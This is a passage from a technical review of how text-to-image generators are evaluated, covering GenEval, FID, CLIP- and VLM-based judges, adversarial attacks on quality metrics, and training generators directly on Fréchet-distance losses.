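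GPT-5.5 is also an automatic grader, so the 84% measures disagreement between two models, not an error rate confirmed by people. The audit left out the pictures that GenEval had passed, so it can't show how many of those passes were wrong. EPIC's own tools had also already accepted most of its final pictures. When GenEval rejects a picture from such a preselected set, the rejection is more likely to be a mistake than it would be among ordinary pictures.

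### What GenEval 2 changes

Kamath and colleagues propose a replacement with 800 harder prompts, each containing between three and ten elements, such as objects, colours, numbers and relations. A vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about a picture, checks each element separately. The picture's score, called Soft-TIFA, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answers. Human annotators found that the best generator completely satisfied only 35.8% of the prompts, so the test can still measure improvement.

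The new score also has a growing gap from human scores, but in the opposite direction. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 5.2, compared with a human score of 2.5, and Gemini scores 44.6, compared with 31.0. Part of the difference comes from the formula. If the model gives four of five elements a probability of 1 of being correct and the fifth only 0.1, the picture scores 0.1^(1/5), or 0.63. A person would mark it as wrong. Better generators produce more near misses like this, so their scores rise faster than the share of fully correct pictures. The score still ranks most of the eight generators correctly, but it is misleading to read 44.6 as the percentage of prompts that Gemini got right.

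### When COCO FID ran against preference

FID scores for text-to-image generators have been known to conflict with human preferences since at least 2023. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain et al., 2023), which introduced PickScore, found that FID on COCO captions ranked generators in nearly the opposite order to people. Podell et al. (2023) reported that SDXL had a worse COCO FID than earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, although people preferred its images.

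This is worse than a score that has stopped improving, because a developer who followed it would have kept the older generator. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) argues that FID suits open-ended prompts poorly because it depends on a set of reference images and assumes that features learned from object classes can represent realism. The reference set probably matters a great deal here. Lee and Kim found that Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures were simpler than COCO photographs. If later generators made even simpler pictures because people like them, their FID would get worse as their appeal increased. Early generators, whose objects were often barely recognisable, could presumably improve on both FID and appeal at once.

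### How well per-image scores agree with people now

Text-to-image researchers now rely more on scores for single pictures. Marjit and colleagues compared such scores with human ratings of how well pictures fit their prompts, using Spearman correlations on seven public datasets. A Spearman correlation measures how similarly two lists are ordered and equals 1 when the orders are identical. The table gives the lowest, highest and average correlation across the datasets.

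| Grader | Type | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP similarity | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| HPSv2 | preference model | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| PickScore | preference model | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| ImageReward | preference model | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| VQAScore | vision-language model | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| DynEval-4B | vision-language model | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

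VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. It did better than CLIPScore and all three preference models on every dataset. DynEval-4B generates questions about the prompt and the objects in the picture, and rates the picture on each of them. It was trained on the answers of a much larger model, without human ratings. DynEval-4B's lead deserves some caution because its developers ran the comparison, but that concern does not apply to VQAScore's advantage over the older scores.

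CLIPScore's low correlations are consistent with the weakness that Lu and colleagues describe, which is that CLIP represents the whole picture with a single vector. Once most pictures contain the right objects, the remaining differences are often in details and arrangement, which that vector represents poorly.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the preference models, because a picture that people like can still get a low rating for fit. The correlations are also for single pictures, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2023 study's correlations for whole generators. Averaging over hundreds of pictures removes much of the noise, so a score with a correlation of 0.5 on single pictures may still rank generators well.

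Mun and colleagues offer a more direct test of preference models on pictures from a current generator, FLUX.2-Klein-9B. On 200 prompts, pictures revised by EPIC scored lower than the unrevised ones on both ImageReward (1.04 versus 1.21) and HPSv3 (10.61 versus 11.01). In a blind comparison, 25 volunteers preferred EPIC's pictures 51.3% of the time for quality and 54.1% for fit to the prompt, counting ties as half. Neither result differed significantly from an even split after correction for multiple comparisons.

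The mismatch was larger for T2I-Copilot, another system that checks and revises pictures. Its HPSv3 score was 8.14, about 2.5 points below EPIC's, yet people preferred EPIC's pictures for quality only 52.0% of the time (95% interval 48.3% to 55.7%). The study was large enough to detect a strong preference, though it could have missed a slight one.

### Where vision-language judges fail

*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on prompts that may also forbid something, such as "a non-wooden bench". Three annotators from a pool of 36 labelled each of 600 pictures, answering one question for every required object and one for every statement about the objects. The majority answer to each question counted, and a picture was correct only if it satisfied every element.

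The annotators accepted 34.3% of the pictures, so a grader that rejected everything would be right 65.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so that grader would score 0, while one in perfect agreement with the annotators would score 100. The table shows kappa for three ways of questioning a judge: about the whole prompt at once, about each element in positive form ("Is the bench wooden?", where the correct answer is "no"), and about each element with forbidden elements in negative form ("Is the bench non-wooden?").

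| Judge | Whole prompt | Each element, positive | Each element, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 |
| VQAScore | 33.6 | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| mPLUG | 7.9 | 16.0 | 10.1 |

A single annotator's labels had a kappa of 65.6 when compared with the majority of the other two. Several judges have a higher kappa, but theirs was measured against the majority of all three annotators, which is a less noisy standard. The higher figures therefore don't show that the judges are more reliable than a person.

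How the questions were asked affected agreement more than the judge's size did. Splitting the prompt into elements raised Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement by 21.5 points, while moving to the 32B version added only 4.6. Negative wording lowered every judge's agreement, by up to 18.8 points. A judge that understood the negation would reverse its answer for every element, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so for only 77.5% of them and the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 40.7%. Careless wording can therefore undo most of the gain from choosing a better model.

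CLIP similarities and preference models did far worse. Elfatairy and colleagues used Kendall's τ, multiplied by 100 here, to measure how well their scores agreed with the share of elements each picture satisfied. PickScore was the best of the six at 27.7 and CLIPScore reached 13.1, compared with 63.3 for Qwen3-VL-32B. All six scored between 20.5 and 49.1 on prompts with one positive statement and no negation. On prompts with a single negated statement, they ranged from −22.2 to 20.7, so some tended to prefer pictures that violated the statement.

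mPLUG accepted only 8.8% of the pictures, even when all the questions were in positive form. This result matters beyond tests of negation because the benchmark DPG-Bench still uses mPLUG as its judge. mPLUG may do better on ordinary prompts than on these unusual ones, but anyone who relies on it should check.

A judge can also become less reliable as new generators come out. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen vision-language model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a correct picture scores higher than an incorrect one. Each version did well on generators released before it and progressively worse on later ones. Unlike GenEval's gap, this decline can't come just from a larger share of correct pictures, because the AUROC doesn't depend on that share. But newer generators may make subtler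 mistakes that any judge would find harder to detect. The figures for the oldest generators are also noisy, since people accepted only about ten of the 400 pictures by Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Asking about one element at a time reduced the decline, perhaps because a simple question depends less on the overall look of a picture. Replacing the judge with a commercial model can make old scores impossible to reproduce. Many recent benchmarks use GPT-4o, which its owner can change or withdraw. GPT-4o also did slightly worse in the GenEval 2 tests, where VQAScore had an AUROC of 91.2% with GPT-4o as the judge and 92.4% with the openly available Qwen3-VL-8B.

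Newer components can also make an older kind of grader reliable again. Elfatairy and colleagues built a checker on the same principle as GenEval, but with recent networks for finding objects, outlining them, estimating depth and recognising colours and materials. Its kappa was 72.0, higher than every judge's except Qwen3-VL-32B's, and it doesn't use questions whose wording could affect the results. That kappa is probably somewhat too high, because the group set the checker's thresholds on 140 of the same 600 pictures.

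## Testing a grader for blind spots without retraining the generator

Human ratings can show that a grader is wrong, but they are expensive and rarely show why. A cheaper way to look for blind spots is to keep the generator fixed, change only which of its pictures are graded or the pixels in them, and recalculate the score. If the score improves but the pictures don't, the grader has a blind spot.

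### Choosing which pictures to keep

The heatmaps by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggested that FID depends heavily on the object Inception-v3 recognises in a picture, so they tested how far FID would fall just from matching the ImageNet classes of generated pictures to those of real ones. They generated the pictures with StyleGAN2, a GAN they trained separately on FFHQ portraits and four other datasets.

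The researchers first matched histograms of top classes. They used Inception-v3 to sort 50,000 real pictures by most probable class and counted the pictures in each. They then kept a generated picture only if its class still had room. For example, if 500 real portraits had "seat belt" as their top class, they would keep 500 generated portraits of that class and discard any beyond that. This lowered FID on FFHQ from 5.30 to 4.70, or 11%, and on the other datasets by 8–11%.

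A more general version of the test doesn't use class labels at all. The group generated 250,000 candidates and gave each candidate a weight *w*ᵢ. They calculated FID as usual, except that the mean and covariance of the generated features *f*ᵢ were now weighted:

m(w) = Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ

C(w) = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − m(w))(fᵢ − m(w))ᵀ / Σ wᵢ

All weights started equal. At each step, the program calculated how a small change in each weight would affect FID, then adjusted the weights to lower FID. This took about 100,000 steps, or two days on one graphics card. The program then sampled 50,000 pictures from the candidates, with probabilities proportional to their weights. It sampled with replacement, so the same picture could appear more than once.

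Weighting generated images can change the score without changing the images themselves. Suppose 20% of real portraits show a bow tie but only 10% of generated ones do. Giving each generated bow-tie portrait a weight of 2.25 and every other generated portrait a weight of 1 raises the generated share to 0.225/(0.225 + 0.9), or 20%, which matches the real share.

The table shows how much the Fréchet distance fell after this resampling. The weights were always optimised for Inception-v3, and the last three columns show the result with other extractors as a check.

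| Pictures | FID before | FID after | Fall, Inception-v3 | Fall, ResNet-50 | Fall, SwAV | Fall, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 1.78 | 66% | 37% | 13% | 4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | 63% | 42% | 9% | 11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | 63% | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | 72% | 38% | 17% | 11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | 42% | 17% | 6% | 5% |

A real improvement of 66% should be obvious in the pictures, but the researchers saw no clear difference. They also compared the 10% of portraits with the largest weights to the 10% with the smallest. Both groups contained realistic faces and faces with clear faults, in roughly equal proportions, so the optimisation had not simply removed the bad pictures.

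The resampled set is better to some extent, since a distribution score is supposed to reward the right share of bow ties, and the CLIP distance did fall by 11% for cats and places. But if the overall mix had become much more realistic, distances computed with the other extractors should also have shown most of the improvement.

In a different comparison, the CLIP distance fell by about 40% and the pictures looked better. The group uses this result to answer another possible objection, that the CLIP distance hardly responds to anything.

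Changing the distance formula doesn't help. The same resampled portraits had an 88% lower KID, and a version of KID with a Gaussian kernel fell by the same percentage, even though nobody had optimised either score. All three scores use Inception features, so they share this blind spot.

### What the top classes reveal

The drop seems to come mainly from features that help tell ImageNet classes apart. ResNet-50, like Inception-v3, was trained on ImageNet labels, and its distance in the table fell by 33–42% on four of the five datasets. The distances changed far less for SwAV, which was trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels, and for CLIP, which was trained on other pictures and their captions.

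To test this explanation, Kynkäänniemi and his co-authors extended the matching from the top class to the top *N*. They marked each picture's *N* most probable classes with 1 and all others with 0, then chose weights that matched the statistics of these marks, including how often two classes were marked together. FID dropped steeply even for small *N* and levelled off slightly above the 1.78 of the full test, while the CLIP distance barely changed. As a control, they marked classes from the middle of each picture's ranking, which lowered FID much less.

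The marks contain no information about whether a face is well drawn, yet they account for most of the possible reduction. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the heatmaps provide.

This blind spot can also affect comparisons in which nobody has tried to manipulate FID. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses features from a network trained on ImageNet, so its training may encourage the generator to produce details that such networks respond to. Compared with a StyleGAN2 model that had about the same FID and similar variety, Projected FastGAN produced visibly more distorted faces and had a much worse CLIP distance. Its developers had also found in a human study that its portraits tended to be worse than StyleGAN2's. Projected FastGAN's design probably improved its FID without a matching improvement in image quality.

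### Adding one pattern to every picture

Resampling can lower FID without improving the pictures. The August 2026 paper that introduced the *AdvFD* training method reports a test in which FID fell while the pictures got worse. The researchers froze the small pMF generator, which has an FID of 3.31, and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its pictures, adjusting it only to lower FID. The pattern covers the pictures with a plainly visible fine texture, yet FID fell to 2.56, a 23% drop.

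The 0.75 improvement is far larger than the variation Dufour and colleagues found between training runs, which would be about 0.04 at this score. A reader who saw only the two FIDs would conclude that the noisy pictures came from a better generator.

A shared pattern can probably do this because it moves the features of many pictures in a similar direction. If the generated features have the wrong mean, such a shift can bring it closer to the real mean. In the earlier two-feature example, the generated mean was off by 1 in the first feature, so subtracting 1 from that feature in every picture would lower the score from 2 to 1. In a real network, the same pattern affects each picture somewhat differently, so the covariances change too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

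The paper doesn't report how strong the pattern was or how the noisy pictures scored under other extractors. The test therefore shows that Inception features have this weakness, but not whether CLIP or DINOv2 features would have detected the noise.

### Changing each picture separately

Tailoring the change to each picture gives much more control over the score. A frozen network's weights are usually public, so an attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score and use this to find such changes. Changes made this way to mislead a network are called adversarial.

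The changes an attacker makes can be tiny because a picture contains so many values. A colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Suppose a score rises or falls by 0.001 times the change in each value. If every value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.01 × 0.001 × √268,203, or 0.005. If the attacker picks the better direction for every value, the effects add up to 2.7, more than 500 times as much. Real networks aren't this simple, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate how the score responds to each value after every step.

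Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, applied this method to FID in both directions. They first altered ImageNet photographs to move each one's features as far as possible from their original position, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but the FID between the two sets was 7,929.

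They then started with random noise and adjusted each image until its features came close to those of one real photograph. The results still looked like noise, but their FID against ImageNet was 1.05, better than the 1.68 for real validation photographs. The comparison is not quite fair, since the noise images were adjusted to match photographs in the reference set.

Alfarra's noise pictures are harder to defend against than Chen's because they nearly copy the features of individual photographs, so any formula that uses only Inception features would rate them highly. Chen's matched only the mean and covariance of real features, which is why ZID could detect them.

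FID rose from 2.65 to 21.81 when the group used truncation, a StyleGAN2 setting that produces cleaner but less varied faces. The group counts this as another failure, but it is weaker evidence because a distribution score should penalise the loss of variety.

### Training the extractor to resist

Alfarra and his co-authors proposed replacing Inception-v3 with an adversarially trained copy, and they call the resulting score R-FID. In adversarial training, an attack alters each picture to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered picture correctly. When they repeated the first attack with the same pixel limit, the more resistant of two such networks gave a distance of 4.5 instead of 7,929.

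The two numbers are on different scales because the networks produce different features. They can be roughly compared using the distance between ordinary StyleGAN2 portraits and real ones, which was 113.8 with the resistant network and about 2.65 with the standard one. Relative to these distances, the attack had a small effect on the resistant network's score and a very large effect on the standard network's. When the researchers allowed larger changes, the worse score at least came with visible patterns, which resembled parts of objects.

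Resistance to attack doesn't guarantee better grading. Alfarra and colleagues interpret the value of 113.8 as evidence that StyleGAN2's portraits are still far from real ones. The high value could also mean that the network is too sensitive to differences people don't notice. Only human ratings could test that explanation.

Some evidence suggests that such training can bring features closer to human perception. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 as measures of how similar two pictures are. Fine-tuning the networks to resist attacks brought their similarity scores closer to people's judgements, even on unaltered pictures. This is surprising, because making a network resistant usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. The result concerns pairs of pictures, so it may not carry over to a Fréchet distance between large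 sets.

### Attacks on per-image quality scores

Scores for single pictures are easier to attack because the attacker doesn't have to control the statistics of a whole set. In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) tested 15 no-reference graders, which score the quality of a picture or video without an original to compare it with. They tried nine attacks designed to raise the scores, and every grader was vulnerable to some extent.

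The table shows five of the graders. The first two columns of numbers measure how far an attack shifted the distribution of scores, where 0 means no shift and a negative number means a shift in the wrong direction. The last column is the average gain over all attacks, on a scale where ordinary pictures score between 0 and 1.

| Grader | One pattern for all pictures | Many small steps per picture | Average gain |
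|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | −0.39 | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| NIMA | −0.02 | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| FPR | 1.71 | 3.34 | 2.59 |

FPR's scores rose by more than twice the normal range. CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to compare a picture with text prompts about quality, was the most resistant of the 15 graders to most attacks that took many steps. It was much less resistant to a single pattern added to every picture, an attack that lowered MANIQA's scores instead of raising them. Resistance to one attack is therefore a poor guide to resistance to another.

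Many of the more resistant graders crop or resize the picture before rating it, which may disrupt finely tuned changes. But these graders also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether cropping or resizing makes them more resistant.

*SEGA* (2025) presents a black-box attack on no-reference quality scores. The attack needs no access to the target grader's internals, such as its weights, and is designed to transfer from one grader to another. A second grader is still a useful check on the first, but pictures that mislead one may also mislead the other.

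### Whether CLIP and DINOv2 resist better

The CLIP distance fell by only 4%, which shows that CLIP doesn't share most of Inception-v3's blind spot. It doesn't show that CLIP is harder to manipulate, because the weights in that test were optimised only for Inception-v3. Measuring CLIP's own blind spots would require the reverse experiment, with weights optimised for the CLIP distance.

The evidence suggests that CLIP has such blind spots. CLIP-IQA's scores rose under attack, and the standard versions of CLIP and DINOv2 could be improved by adversarial fine-tuning. It is therefore safer to treat both as having different weaknesses from Inception-v3. That difference still makes them useful for checking Inception-v3 results, provided that nobody has optimised the images for them too.

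### Damaging pictures in steps

The opposite test damages a set of pictures in increasing steps, and a reliable score should get worse at each one. The damage has to be visible, because a reliable score shouldn't respond to changes people can't see.

FID passes the simplest versions of this test. Jayasumana and colleagues acknowledge that it rises as expected when pictures become noisier or blurrier. They therefore tried more complicated damage using VQGAN, a network that converts a picture into a grid of codes and back. They gave each code a fixed chance of being replaced by a random one, then converted the grid back into a picture. When that chance was 20%, the pictures were clearly distorted.

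The damage nevertheless improved the FID of pictures by the text-to-image generator Muse from 21.40 to 18.02. Their CMMD, which uses CLIP features, correctly got worse, from 0.721 to 1.190. The damaged pictures also had a slightly better FID than those from the shortened Muse model, which scored 18.42 and lost the earlier human comparison.

Part of the explanation may be that generated pictures tend to be simpler than the COCO photographs in the reference set, and the random codes add some of the missing clutter. This can't be the whole explanation, because FID also improved over the first few levels of damage when the group damaged COCO photographs and compared them with the undamaged originals.

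Damaging one part of a picture can show which details a grader misses. In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan blurred one region at a time in real FFHQ portraits and measured the Fréchet distance to the originals with six extractors. To make the results comparable, they divided each distance by the distance for completely blurred portraits. Inception-v3 hardly responded to blurred eyes, and SwAV hardly responded to blurred eyes, noses or mouths. CLIP responded clearly to blurring in every region, whatever the region's size.

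Training a network on faces was not enough to make it detect blurred eyes, noses and mouths. A network trained to classify race, age and gender missed them, as did a version of SwAV trained on FFHQ. A network trained to recognise individual people detected them, presumably because telling faces apart depends on these features. A team choosing an extractor for portraits should therefore consider the training task as well as the training images.

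Kabra and Balakrishnan also varied the content of the pictures. They made pairs of synthetic faces that differed in one attribute, such as a hat or wrinkled skin, and mixed them into sets in which different shares of the faces had that attribute. With Inception-v3, the distance between sets grew most when the share of faces with hats differed, and hardly changed with skin texture or facial expression. The pairs were imperfect because editing one attribute of a generated face often changes others slightly.

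The test can also be run in the other direction, with images that improve in steps. Lee and Kim point out that stronger guidance raises Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score but steadily worsens its FID against COCO. Some of the worsening in FID is expected, because guidance reduces variety.

The similar rise in FID with more sampling steps was the net result of two opposite changes, which a single FID can't show. Along the 440 or so feature directions that contributed most to the distance, the increase was 1.62 times the total rise. Along the other 1,600, the distance fell by 0.62 times the total rise, because the extra steps slightly reduced the spread of the features there. Lee and Kim warn that developers often accept a faster sampling method because its FID is no higher than before, even though individual pictures may have become worse.

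### Interpreting a passed test

One clear failure proves that a grader has a blind spot, but a pass shows only that it handled the changes tested. For example, FID passes tests with noise and blur but fails with random codes. An unsuccessful attack may also have been too weak. Alfarra and colleagues used 100 steps per picture, and a longer or better search might have found more.

Even a grader that puts every kind of damage in the right order can weigh the kinds wrongly. R-FID, for example, rose at every step when the group added noise or blur to ImageNet photographs:

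| Damage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 16.65 | 61.33 | 128.8 | 198.3 |
| Blur | 15.54 | 54.07 | 78.67 | 89.11 |

At level 1, noise and blur score almost the same, but at level 4 noise scores more than twice as high. The test doesn't show whether people would find the noise twice as bad as the blur, or even worse at all. R-FID could therefore pass both tests and still incorrectly rank a generator that makes noisy pictures against one that makes blurry pictures. Checking this would require people to compare the two kinds of damage.

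A failed test doesn't show how often the fault affects ordinary comparisons. A normal generator is unlikely to produce noise whose features match those of photographs, so an FID of 1.05 for such noise provides little evidence about how FID ranks two ordinary generators. The fault matters much more when someone optimises pictures for the score. The resampling test is closer to normal use because all its pictures are unaltered StyleGAN2 outputs. Projected FastGAN shows that a similar effect can arise without deliberate search.

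The results also apply only to the exact network tested. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues calculated the FID of the same StyleGAN2 generator on FFHQ with the Inception-v3 networks supplied for TensorFlow and PyTorch, which have different weights. The FID was 5.30 with the TensorFlow network and 30% lower, at 3.69, with the PyTorch network. That difference is larger than the effect of the added noise pattern, so scores from before and after a change are comparable only if both were calculated with the same network file.

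## Training a generator to lower its feature distance

Training a generator on a score changes every picture it makes afterwards, whereas resampling pictures or altering their pixels leaves the generator unchanged. Over a typical run of more than 100,000 steps, the generator can learn to exploit whatever the extractor fails to detect. Developers can train a generator toward a better score by accident, or they can use the score itself as the training goal.

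### Pressure nobody intended

Training can unintentionally favor a low FID, as it did with Projected FastGAN, whose faces looked worse than StyleGAN2's at a similar FID. Its discriminator used features from EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier with a different design from Inception-v3. A generator can therefore gain an advantage on FID by training with another network that was trained on the same labels as Inception-v3. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect the same can happen when developers use ImageNet classifiers to select training images or guide sampling.

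They still consider FID dependable for following a single training run, and they say improvements from tuning ordinary settings generally go with better pictures. Part of the support for this comes from conversations with people who have trained over 10,000 generators, not from an experiment. FID becomes unreliable when two generators differ in design or training and one happens to reproduce ImageNet-like details better. In such cases, they recommend checking any gain with a Fréchet distance on features from a network that never trained on ImageNet labels.

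Many recent generators learn from DINOv2 itself, so it may not be an independent extractor for that check. REPA adds a training term that pulls the generator's internal features towards DINOv2's features of the same picture. In RAE, the generator produces the features of a pretrained network such as DINOv2, and a decoder turns those features into pixels. If this only taught generators to match DINOv2's features, their distances should fall far more under DINOv2 than under other extractors. The table gives the distance ratios that Yang and colleagues measured, where real validation photographs score 1. It includes SiT-XL/2 trained without and with REPA, and REPA-E, a later version of REPA that also trains the part of the system that compresses pictures.

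| Generator | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-v2 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2 | 1.26 | 2.02 | 7.89 | 5.62 | 16.14 | 17.69 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 0.85 | 1.22 | 4.27 | 3.85 | 9.87 | 12.65 |
| Fall with REPA | 33% | 40% | 46% | 31% | 39% | 28% |
| REPA-E | 0.70 | 1.28 | 2.44 | 2.52 | 5.04 | 6.28 |
| RAE-XL | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 7.87 |

With REPA, the DINOv2 ratio falls most, but every ratio falls by at least 28%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on which extractor does the grading. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the same two generators with a different distance and 14 extractors. The DINOv2 ratio fell by 20% and the average by 15%. Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of REPA. In the tests by Yang's group, for instance, the REPA version used guidance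 during only part of the sampling.

Of the 23 published set-ups that Yang's group scored under each extractor, RAE has the best ratio under SigLIP2 and under DINOv2, the network it learned from, but it ranks fourth under MAE and CLIP and 19th under ConvNeXt-v2. DINOv2 alone places RAE ahead of REPA-E, while the six-extractor average reverses the order. RAE's first place under SigLIP2 suggests that its strength isn't confined to DINOv2. Still, DINOv2 is a poor choice for deciding a close contest between RAE and a generator that never used DINOv2.

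### How FD-loss works

FD-loss, a method that Yang and colleagues published in April 2026, trains a generator directly to lower the Fréchet distance. A reliable distance needs tens of thousands of pictures, but each training step has to calculate how every weight of the generator affects the loss. There is enough memory to do this for a batch of 1,024 pictures, but not for tens of thousands. When the group trained the small pMF generator on the distance of each batch alone, the generator's FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

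FD-loss gets round this by estimating the distance from many pictures and learning from only a few of them:

1. Before training, the program calculates the mean and covariance of the real features. It also generates 50,000 pictures with the untouched generator to get starting values for the generated features.
2. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 new pictures and the frozen extractor turns them into features.
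3. The program mixes the batch into two running averages, one of the features (m) and one of their products (S):
   m ← 0.999 m + 0.001 m(batch)
   S ← 0.999 S + 0.001 S(batch)
   The covariance is then C = S − mmᵀ.
4. It calculates the Fréchet distance between these running statistics and the real ones.
5. It adjusts the generator's weights to lower that distance, treating everything from earlier batches as a constant.

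The running averages reflect roughly the last thousand batches, or about a million pictures, but only the current batch of 1,024 affects the weights. After the first step, training uses only the statistics of the real pictures, not the pictures themselves. Batches can also be much smaller; *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* describes fine-tuning with 32 pictures per step.

Yang's group also tried keeping the features of recent pictures in a queue. A queue of 50,000 worked nearly as well as the running averages, with an FID of 0.89 against 0.81. A queue of 500,000 contained so many outdated pictures that FDr6, the average ratio over six extractors, rose from 13.70 to 17.67 even though FID still improved to 1.22.

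What the loss does to a single picture is easiest to see with one feature. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, show that lowering the distance pushes each generated feature towards a target:

target = real mean + (real standard deviation / generated standard deviation) × (feature − generated mean)

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 across the real pictures, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across the generated ones. A generated picture with the value 1 gets the target 0, one with the value 0 gets −2, and one with the value 2 gets 2. The target depends only on the picture's feature and the statistics of the two sets, so a bicycle with a melted wheel gets no correction if its feature already matches its target.

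The loss also ignores class labels. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) points out that the loss matches the overall distribution of features, not the distribution for each class. A generator that swapped lemons and limes would have the same loss as one that got both right. In practice, the generator has already learned its classes in earlier training, and FD-loss only has to preserve what it learned.

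### Training on one extractor and testing on another

FD-loss works with any extractor, so it can directly test how far a gain under one extractor carries over to others. Yang and colleagues trained copies of the small pMF generator with different extractors, all for the same number of steps. Each row below is one trained generator, and the columns from Inception-v3 to CLIP give its distance ratio under each extractor.

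| Trained on | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-v2 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No FD-loss | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 1.64 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
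| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception-v3 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 4.99 | 8.66 | 6.83 | 13.75 | 0.89 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 0.94 | 4.20 |

Each extractor's ratio is lowest for the generator trained on that extractor alone. Training on Inception-v3 cut the FID from 3.31 to 0.81 but lowered FDr6 only from 13.70 to 10.81. Training on SigLIP2 raised the FID to 7.71 but lowered FDr6 to 5.85. A developer using FID to choose among the five generators trained on a single extractor would reject the one with the best FDr6.

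The comparison favors SigLIP2 because FDr6 includes the extractor used in training, and SigLIP2's own ratio accounts for 58% of that generator's improvement. Excluding the extractor used in training is fairer, and SigLIP2 still leads, though by less than FDr6 suggests. Training on SigLIP2 lowered the average of the other five ratios by 38%, from 10.23 to 6.30, while training on Inception-v3 lowered the average of its other five by 20%, from 16.04 to 12.88.

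The CLIP column is the most useful because none of these generators trained on CLIP. Its ratio improved in every row. The fall after training on SigLIP2 may be partly because both networks learned from captions, but that can't explain the 43% fall after training on MAE, which learned without text by filling in hidden patches. This is good evidence that FD-loss changes something more general than the features it trains on.

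The rise in FID after training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 is harder to interpret. Inception-v3 may be penalising a real improvement, or the generators may have developed a fault that only Inception-v3 detects. Yang and colleagues favour the first explanation because the pictures show better object structure.

FID became much less useful for distinguishing generators when the group moved to larger generators and other families. The group trained nine generators using Inception-v3 features alone, three sizes each of pMF, iMF and JiT. Their final FIDs were all between 0.72 and 0.79, while their FDr6 ranged from 4.86 to 22.48. JiT-B had the worst FDr6, but its FID of 0.76 was slightly better than the 0.77 of pMF-B, whose FDr6 was less than half as high.

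For JiT, a multi-step generator, training on Inception-v3 made FDr6 worse at all three sizes, for example from 15.65 to 22.48 for the smallest. The comparison is a little harsh because the original JiT uses 200 passes through its network per picture and the trained version uses one. Without FD-loss, a single pass of the large JiT produces hardly anything recognisable, with an FID of 292 and an FDr6 of 215. Training on Inception-v3 alone brought that FDr6 down to about 13, so the features clearly contain a great deal of usable information about pictures, though not enough for the one-pass model to match the original's FDr6.

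### When the extractor is DINOv2

Inception-v3 is an old network, and a better extractor might force the pictures to become realistic. Feng and colleagues tested this with DINOv2, whose scores agreed much better with human error rates in the 2023 study by Stein and colleagues. They took the large pMF generator, already trained with FD-loss on three other extractors, and trained it further on DINOv2 alone. They trained with a kernel distance and measured the result with a distance based on random projections, so that exploiting a weakness in the training formula could not improve the result.

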